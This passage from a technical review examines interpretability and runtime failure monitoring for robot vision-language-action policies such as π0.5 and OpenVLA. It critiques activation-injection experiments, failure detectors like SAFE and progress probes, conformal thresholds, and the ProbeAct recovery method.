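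As a control, the researchers overwrote the same π0.5 layers with random vectors of the same magnitude. Based on the sign of Δ, 45.5% of the 200 episodes were classified as following task A, about what guessing would give. The edited actions resembled neither recording, with an average cosine of at most 0.02 with each task's actions. The robot still completed task B in 30% of the LIBERO-Goal episodes, down from 95% without the edit, but in none of the LIBERO-Object episodes.

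### Why the arm returned to the recorded position

Grant and colleagues ran the real-arm replays described earlier on a UR10e arm, using a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. They swapped activations between stacking blocks and putting a soft toy in a bowl. The arm always switched to stacking. It completed the switch to the toy task in 18 of 26 runs, and in the other eight it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. Random directions produced the injected task in 0 of 25 runs and 1 of 23, although the paper's abstract says they failed every time.

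When the researchers moved the object, the arm still went to the recorded position every time. It closed on nothing, or picked up another block if one was there. The researchers conclude that the activations hold a "coordinate-bound motor program", a stored movement tied to a place in the workspace rather than to an object.

The intervention makes this result almost unavoidable. Apart from the starting noise, the last layer's activations fully determine the action. Overwriting them at every denoising step fixes the path from noise to action, whatever the camera shows. If a_A is the recorded action, ε_A its starting noise and ε_B the new noise, the result is

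a = a_A + (ε_B − ε_A)

Suppose the recorded noise was −0.4 and the denoising steps added 1.2, giving an action of 0.8. Starting from 0.1 instead gives 1.3, while starting from −0.4 again gives exactly 0.8. Grant and colleagues confirmed in simulation that reusing the noise reproduces the original action. They also reused the noise on the real arm, so the robot was in effect replaying its earlier commands.

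A policy that locates objects perfectly would behave the same way under this test. In the recorded run, it would find the toy and represent a movement to that spot in its last layers. Writing those activations back after the toy had moved would send the arm to the old spot, even if the policy tracked the toy in every ordinary run. The unedited runs are therefore more informative, and in those the arm did go to the moved object. Injecting activations at earlier layers would be a fairer test, because the remaining layers could still use the new scene to correct the movement.

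The simulated runs used fresh noise, so they were not exact replays. In two test draws, the noise changed the action by two to four times its own length. This may be why the injected runs in one LIBERO-Goal test had an average cosine of only 0.55 with task A's actions. They still counted as following A because their cosine with task B's actions was 0.15.

When the recorded steps were shuffled into random order, 87% of 54 episodes still counted as following task A, compared with 100% in the original order. Shuffled steps are unlikely to form a coherent attempt to pick something up, so a high score may only mean that the arm tended to move in task A's general direction. A stricter measure compares the shape of the gripper's whole path. By that measure, π0.5 followed task A in 90.7% of LIBERO-Goal episodes, but in only 45.8% of 24 LIBERO-10 episodes. The researchers attribute the low LIBERO-10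 figure to injected runs that ended early.

Injection also pushes the network's activations outside their normal range. Grant and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to layer 16 activations from six tasks and injected activations from four others. The injected activations were 46.9 units from the centre on average, compared with 18.0 for ordinary ones, and only 0.4% fell within the range that covers 95% of ordinary activations. When the fit included the four source tasks, the averages were 32.9 and 20.0. They note that random directions were at least as far away and did not produce task A's movement, so distance alone cannot have caused it. But the network was still in a state it never reaches by itself, because its last layers received activations from one scene while the earlier layers processed another.

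### Do unedited policies replay stored movements?

The best evidence for replay comes from tests that move the objects without editing the policy. Grant and colleagues cite results from LIBERO-PRO, where π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38% when objects were placed in new positions. A policy that repeats stored movements would fail this way, but so would one that locates the object correctly and has never learned to reach that position.

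Shi and colleagues painted over parts of the camera images while π0.5 was running. Replacing the target object with background colour cut success by 76 points on average over the four LIBERO suites, whereas doing the same to the robot's arm, but not its gripper, cut it by 7. Covering the target with a black patch, which still marks its position, cut success by 46 points. This suggests that the policy uses the object's appearance and position to guide the arm, since a policy that only recognised a familiar scene and replayed a movement should manage better without the target. The test can't exclude replay, though, because erasing the target also makes the scene less familiar.

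Small benchmarks may encourage replay because their demonstrations leave little else to learn. To test this, Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 or 1,693 episodes of LIBERO-Goal and repeated the injection. In all three versions, 54 of 54 episodes followed task A, and the researchers conclude that the effect doesn't depend on the amount of data. But overwriting the last two layers would probably give this result even if the amount of data did affect replay. A better test would be to run the three policies unedited with the objects moved. More demonstrations of the same layouts also add little variety, which is more likely to matter than quantity.

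Jiang and colleagues looked for the effect of fine-tuning inside π0.5. They split the instruction tokens' activations into 12 components and fitted each one with the scene, the target, or both. The share of variance that only the scene explains is

U_scene = R²(both) − R²(target alone)

and U_target is defined the same way with the roles reversed. If both together explain 0.9 of a component's variance, the target alone 0.7 and the scene alone 0.3, then U_scene is 0.2 and U_target is 0.6. After fine-tuning, the scene's share rose and the target's share fell in all 12 components, at every layer they analysed from layer 2 onwards.

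We would expect this if the policy learned to infer the target from the scene, but also if fine-tuning made the instruction tokens take in more information from the images, which a policy needs to do to find the milk. The researchers don't claim that the shift causes the failure.

Grant and colleagues suggest that the fault is probably in the action expert if the arm moves confidently to the wrong place, and in the backbone if the arm never commits to a movement. They base this rule on experiments that injected activations into one part or the other. The rule may mislead here. It would blame the action expert when a robot wrongly reaches for the ketchup, but the knockouts and the restored goals suggest that π0.5's backbone determines the goal, so the expert may be correctly carrying out a wrong choice made in the backbone.

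When a robot does not follow its instruction, the policy has most likely failed to connect the object's name to the right object. The name is preserved in the instruction tokens, and the arm can usually reach whichever object the policy selects. In one π0.5 run that Jiang and colleagues illustrate, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce. A single example can't establish the pattern, and attention may not cause the choice.

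Researchers could settle the question more directly by fine-tuning two copies of π0.5 on the same scenes with the same number of demonstrations. In each scene, the first copy's demonstrations would always have the same target, while the second copy's would target each of the six objects in turn. If only the second copy picks up the milk on request, the demonstrations caused the failure, and comparing the two copies layer by layer would show where the word "milk" starts to affect the choice of object.

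## Predicting failure from a policy's activations

A runtime monitor checks a policy during a run and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. The alarm can be useful before anyone has explained the mistake, for example to stop a robot that picks up the ketchup when someone asked for the milk. Many monitors use the policy's activations as input, because the policy already computes them and a small probe adds almost no delay.

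A monitor can predict failure from a signal that the policy doesn't use. Suppose one layer encodes that the can has slipped out of the gripper, but no later layer uses this information, so the arm carries on to the basket. An alarm based on that information would still be correct. But the signal has to keep predicting failure where the robot will work, and one that accompanied failure in the training runs may not predict it in a new kitchen.

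### Choosing a signal

| Signal | Runs needed to fit it | What triggers an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success or failure | Successful and failed | A probe predicts failure |
| Task progress | Successful only | The robot falls behind schedule |
| Confidence of an action probe | Any, with recorded actions | The probe can't tell which way the arm will move |
| Distance from familiar activations | Successful, sometimes also failed | The activations are unlike those in successful runs |

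Distance is the easiest to calculate, but it can treat anything new as a failure, including a harmless new tablecloth.

To measure confidence, the analyst trains a probe on the policy's activations to classify the direction of the next movement. Confidence is high if the probe gives "left" a probability of 0.95, and low if it gives "left" 0.40 and "forward" 0.35. Yang and Mokalla tested this signal on π0.5's action expert in LIBERO (*Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*). It predicted failure better than summaries of the policy's attention or probes for the gripper's state. They also tested probes trained on random labels and found that meaningful direction labels mattered. Their features summarise whole episodes, so the result doesn't establish that the signal would give a warning in time.

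The ketchup mistake could go undetected by several of these signals. The arm moves smoothly towards a familiar object and makes normal progress, so the activations may look like those of a successful run. A monitor's test data should therefore include runs in which the robot skilfully does the wrong task.

### Scoring a monitor and setting its threshold

Most studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate (the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm) against the false-alarm rate (the share of successful runs that do) for every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. If three failed runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three successful ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the failed run scores higher in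 seven of the nine pairs, and the AUROC is 0.78.

A working monitor needs one threshold, and conformal prediction sets it from successful runs that the analyst has kept out of training. In the simplest version, the analyst records the highest score in each of n such runs and sorts them. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, the threshold is the k-th smallest, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 39 runs and α = 0.05, k is 38. A new successful run is equally likely to take any of 40 places in the ranking, and it exceeds the threshold only in the top two, which gives 2/40 = 5%. With fewer than 19 runs, k is larger than n and no threshold can promise 5%.

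The calculation has to use each run's highest score. If 5% of time steps in successful runs exceed the threshold and each run contains the equivalent of 30 independent steps, 79% of those runs will trigger at least one alarm.

Functional conformal prediction lets the threshold change during a run, which helps when scores normally rise with time. Both this version and the one with a fixed threshold assume that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, for example because they all come from the same tasks and conditions.

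The guarantee covers only the false-alarm rate, not the share of failures the monitor catches or the probability that an alarm is right. Suppose 10 of 100 runs fail, and the monitor has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. On average, it raises 8 true alarms and 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 false ones, so 8/12.5 = 64% of its alarms are right. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, 94% of alarms would be right if half the runs failed, but only 14% if one in a hundred failed. The AUROC would be the same in all three cases. Many studies test on data in which about half the runs fail, which makes alarms look more trustworthy than they would be with a policy that rarely fails.

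Lead time, the interval between the alarm and the failure, also matters. If the robot runs at 50 steps a second, an alarm 25 steps before it drops a glass leaves half a second to react.

### SAFE, a detector trained on successes and failures

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, trained one failure detector for many tasks. It reads the policy's last layer, and the only label it needs is whether each run succeeded. One version applies a small MLP g to the activation e at each step and adds up the results:

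s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

Here σ maps each value to between 0 and 1. Training raises this sum in failed runs and lowers it in successful ones. The other version uses an LSTM, which can account for the order of events.

In LIBERO, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues to the time limit. Gu and colleagues point out that a detector that only counted elapsed time would therefore separate successful from failed runs perfectly, so they compared all runs of a task at the same time step, the length of the task's shortest run. The table gives AUROC on tasks not used to train the detectors.

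| Detector | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | π0, LIBERO-10 | π0, SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest action-token probability | 0.538 | 0.694 | – | – |
| Variance of ten sampled actions | 0.654 | 0.745 | 0.752 | 0.679 |
| Distance to stored activations | 0.695 | 0.846 | 0.703 | 0.713 |
| SAFE, MLP | 0.735 | 0.804 | 0.733 | 0.848 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 0.725 | 0.845 | 0.711 | 0.801 |

The MLP version averages 0.780 over the four columns, and the distance measure averages 0.739. Most of this lead comes from SimplerEnv, another simulator, where each of two robots had only one unseen task at a time. On the three LIBERO columns, the averages are 0.757 and 0.748. Action variance did slightly better than SAFE for π0, but sampling ten actions slows the policy by half or more, while SAFE adds less than a millisecond.

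Even after the time is equalised, a detector can score well on tasks seen in training by recognising the task. If one task fails in 10% of runs and another in 60%, a detector that outputs only the task's failure rate gets an AUROC of 0.77 when both tasks have the same number of runs. Scoring each task separately would remove this effect.

The real-robot test excluded both shortcuts. Gu and colleagues collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks on a Franka arm, and all runs of a task had the same length. SAFE's MLP version did best, but no method scored above 0.64 on unseen tasks. The researchers suggest that scores were low because failures in these more varied tasks had less in common.

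They also say that a score above the conformal threshold lets the user declare a failure with "nominal confidence" 1 − α. This is misleading because, in the worked case, 36% of the alarms were wrong even though the false-alarm rate was 5%. The exchangeability assumption also fails on unseen tasks, because the calibration runs come from other tasks.

### Progress probes trained only on successes

Failed runs can be expensive to collect, especially if they involve broken glasses. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, avoid the need for them. They label each step t of a successful run of length T with the fraction of time remaining, 1 − t/T, and fit a linear probe to π0.5's averaged backbone activations. The alarm score is the probe's estimate p minus the fraction that should remain in an average successful run of length μ:

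s_t = p_t − (1 − t/μ)

If successful runs average 200 steps, 40% of the task should remain at step 120. If the probe estimates that 70% remains, the score is 0.3 and the robot is behind schedule.

The researchers tested the probe on 600 simulated runs, half of them failures. SAFE and the fine-tuned version of Robometer, a video model with 4 billion parameters, also trained on failed runs. The detection rates below are percentages, measured at thresholds that gave 5% false alarms.

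| Monitor | AUROC per run | Detected by 25% of the run | By 50% | By 75% | By the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.909 | 0 | 19 | 54 | 64 |
| SAFE, MLP | 0.930 | 0 | 8 | 41 | 77 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 0.923 | 11 | 37 | 59 | 72 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.922 | 0 | 34 | 62 | 72 |

SAFE's MLP version has the highest AUROC but caught only 8% of failures by the halfway point. The LSTM version looks better for an operator who needs time to step in.

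The formula for the progress score includes elapsed time, t, so the score has the same problem that Gu and colleagues corrected for. Suppose a useless probe always outputs 0.5, successful runs stop at about 200 steps and failed ones continue to 500. The highest score would be about 0.5 in a successful run and 2.0 in a failed one, so the monitor would separate them almost perfectly. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't report a baseline that uses only elapsed time, but one of their comparisons suggests that time doesn't explain the whole result. With the same formula, a probe on the activations of the original Robometer reached only 0.61, compared with 0.93 for π0.5 in that test. A probe on the original PaliGemma reached 0.88, so much of the signal doesn't depend on robot training.

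On unseen simulated tasks, the progress probe scored 0.900 per run and a measure of uncertainty in the policy's actions scored 0.843. A detector of unusual camera images scored 0.874 on familiar tasks but 0.661 on unseen ones, which might be expected because it treats novelty as a sign of failure.

The real-robot results are less consistent. The researchers tested six tasks with ten successful and ten failed runs each, and scored individual time steps after marking by hand when each failure began. The AUROC was 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy and 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which is worse than chance. When they left tasks out of the training data, the pouring score rose to 0.84. A change that large suggests ten failures per task are too few for a reliable score. The paper reports an average of 0.78 for the probes trained on all six tasks, but the six task scores average 0.72.

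### Do frozen policies know whether they will succeed?

A VLA trained only by imitation has no value network to estimate future reward, but Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, looked for something similar in its activations. They used 1,400 LIBERO-Goal runs, and gave each step of a successful run the label

v_t = 0.99^(T−1−t)

This is about 0.37 a hundred steps before the last step, where it reaches 1. Every step of a failed run has the label 0. The table gives the R² of linear probes on the best layer of each network.

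| What the probe reads | New runs of familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.755 | 0.549 |
| π0.5 | 0.738 | 0.551 |
| DINOv2, an image network | 0.690 | 0.510 |
| Random projection | 0.557 | 0.392 |
| Robot's own joint and gripper measurements | 0.201 | 0.111 |
| Elapsed share of the run | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| Task identity | −0.001 | −0.002 |

The VLAs' activations predicted failure clearly better than elapsed time and task identity did, but they scored only 0.04 to 0.07 higher than DINOv2's. DINOv2 has no robot training, so most of the signal seems to be visible in the image. π0.5's best score also came from its vision encoder, before the language model. A monitor can still use the signal, but the result is weak evidence that the policy has learned to estimate its own probability of success.

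Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of frames from the same task and time step. The main π0.5 probe gave the higher score to the frame with the higher label in 94% of 4,605 pairs, which is good evidence that it doesn't simply track elapsed time. But both frames in a pair can come from successful runs. At step 60, a successful run that ends at step 80 has a label of 0.83 and one that ends at step 140 has a label of 0.45, so the probe may just be detecting which robot is further along.

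The shuffled control's score of 50% adds no information, because the control randomly swaps which frame counts as better, and any probe would score about 50% on that, whatever it had learned. Running DINOv2 on the same pairs would be more informative.

The researchers then used the probe to help choose actions. The simulator tried 16 short continuations sampled from π0.5, and a selector picked one. On a plate-pushing task, success rose from 26.7% with the policy's usual decoding to 44.3% with the selector, compared with 33.7% for choosing a continuation at random. On a drawer-opening task, the selector made almost no difference. The selector also used the simulator's reward and favoured any continuation that had already completed the task, so the gain over random choice doesn't isolate the probe's effect. Isolating it would require a comparison with a selector that had the same simulator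 information but no probe.

Transfer also depended on the benchmark. On RobotWin, another simulated benchmark, π0.5 probes had an R² of 0.83 to 0.87 on familiar tasks and −0.78 to −0.93 on unseen ones, far worse than guessing the mean.

### When the camera view or the scene changes

A monitor is most useful when conditions change, but that is also when its training data are least representative. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) placed a black rectangle over OpenVLA's camera image in five LIBERO-10 tasks, which reduced the success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained a logistic probe on activations inside the feed-forward block of layer 16 to recognise the steps just before a failure.

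Within failed runs, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.972. A measure of how much the actions varied under small image changes scored 0.496, no better than chance. But the training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting states and random seed, so the probe may have scored well because the test runs were near copies of training runs. Some failure times are also set by the time limit, which a baseline using only elapsed time could predict. With the camera image shifted instead of partly covered, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.689.

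Steps just before a failure are rare, so Mahato and Ren also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which is the average share of alarms that are correct across different detection rates. It was only 0.352 for the covered images and 0.062 for the shifted ones. They set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of individual time steps, and the monitor gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run with normal images. An operator would soon stop paying attention to warnings this frequent, though some may have been justified, since OpenVLA fails in 43% of such runs.

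*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati et al., 2026) retested SAFE on a real arm with new objects, clutter, different lighting and reworded instructions. With π0, SAFE had an F1 score of 0.41, averaged over nine conformal thresholds, while a monitor that declared every run a failure scored 0.73. With π0-FAST, the scores were 0.75 and 0.77. The always-fail scores imply that about 58% and 62% of the runs failed, and F1 rewards constant alarms when failures are that common. SAFE's average also includes some thresholds that nobody would choose. Even so, a monitor with SAFE's scores would be hard to rely on in that setting.

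The proposed remedy is to include altered scenes and instructions in both the training and the calibration runs. This raised the F1 scores to 0.54 and 0.81, but with π0 the monitor still did worse than one that always raises an alarm. Altered calibration runs help only if the changes resemble those the robot will meet, and they don't restore the conformal guarantee for other changes.

### Using a decoded position to recover

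An alarm can stop a robot but doesn't help it recover. *ProbeAct* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe to help OpenVLA-OFT recover when it reaches for the wrong place. This failure seems to be common. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tests for it by swapping the positions of the requested object and another object. Five VLAs then closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had been in training, although π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

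ProbeAct's probe is an MLP that predicts the 3D positions of the relevant objects from image tokens at layer 8. It keeps a coarse 4 × 4 grid of the image instead of averaging all the tokens, which raised R² from 0.926 to 0.968. Across 300 simulated episodes with changed layouts, the researchers compared the probe's error with the distance between the object and the place where the gripper first closed.

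| Episodes | Probe error | Gripper's distance from the object |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 3.4 cm | 7.8 cm |
| Failed | 10.4 cm | 34.9 cm |

(The paper's text gives 12.4 centimetres for the probe's error in failed episodes.) The researchers conclude that the policy still locates the object and that the fault lies entirely in the action head. The table supports a weaker claim. In failed episodes the probe's estimate was much closer to the object than the gripper was, but its error tripled, and 10 centimetres is enough to miss a can. As with any nonlinear probe, the MLP may also be computing the position rather than reading it from the policy's activations. The recovery method can use the probe whether or not the researchers' conclusion is right.

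Failure detection uses simple rules about movement. If the gripper closes completely, it has grasped nothing. If it rises and the probe indicates that the object hasn't, the grasp has also failed. After a first failure, the system pushes the arm back and lets the policy try again. If the arm fails in the same area again, the system puts an invisible sphere of radius r around the failed position c and limits movement towards it. With the gripper at x, it calculates

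h = ‖x − c‖² − r²

and changes the commanded movement u as little as possible so that 2(x − c)·u ≥ −γh, where γ sets how quickly the arm may approach. If the sphere's radius is 5 centimetres and the gripper is 6 centimetres from its centre, h is 36 − 25 = 11. With γ = 1, a command to move 3 centimetres straight towards the centre shrinks to 0.92, while sideways movement doesn't change. The sphere keeps the arm away from the wrong place, and the policy still has to find the right one.

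ProbeAct raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on LIBERO-Plus from 69.6% to 74.1%. The largest gains came when the robot's starting position was changed (31.9% to 40.3%) and when the camera view was changed (56.4% to 63.8%). ProbeAct also helped a version of the policy that had been trained on such changes. With changed starting positions, that version's success rate rose from 28.0% to 32.2%.

The intervention may also break some runs. Across 2,591 LIBERO-Goal variants, Zhang and colleagues list 1,643 that succeeded with and without ProbeAct, 151 that it rescued and 724 that failed either way. They do not account for the other 73. If only the unmodified policy completed those, the net gain is 78, about half the number rescued.

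All these tests were in simulation, where contact is simpler and gripper readings are cleaner than on a real arm. Some rules, such as the one for a fully closed gripper, don't need the policy's activations. Running the same recovery system without the probe, and again with positions from a separate object detector, would show how much the activations contribute.
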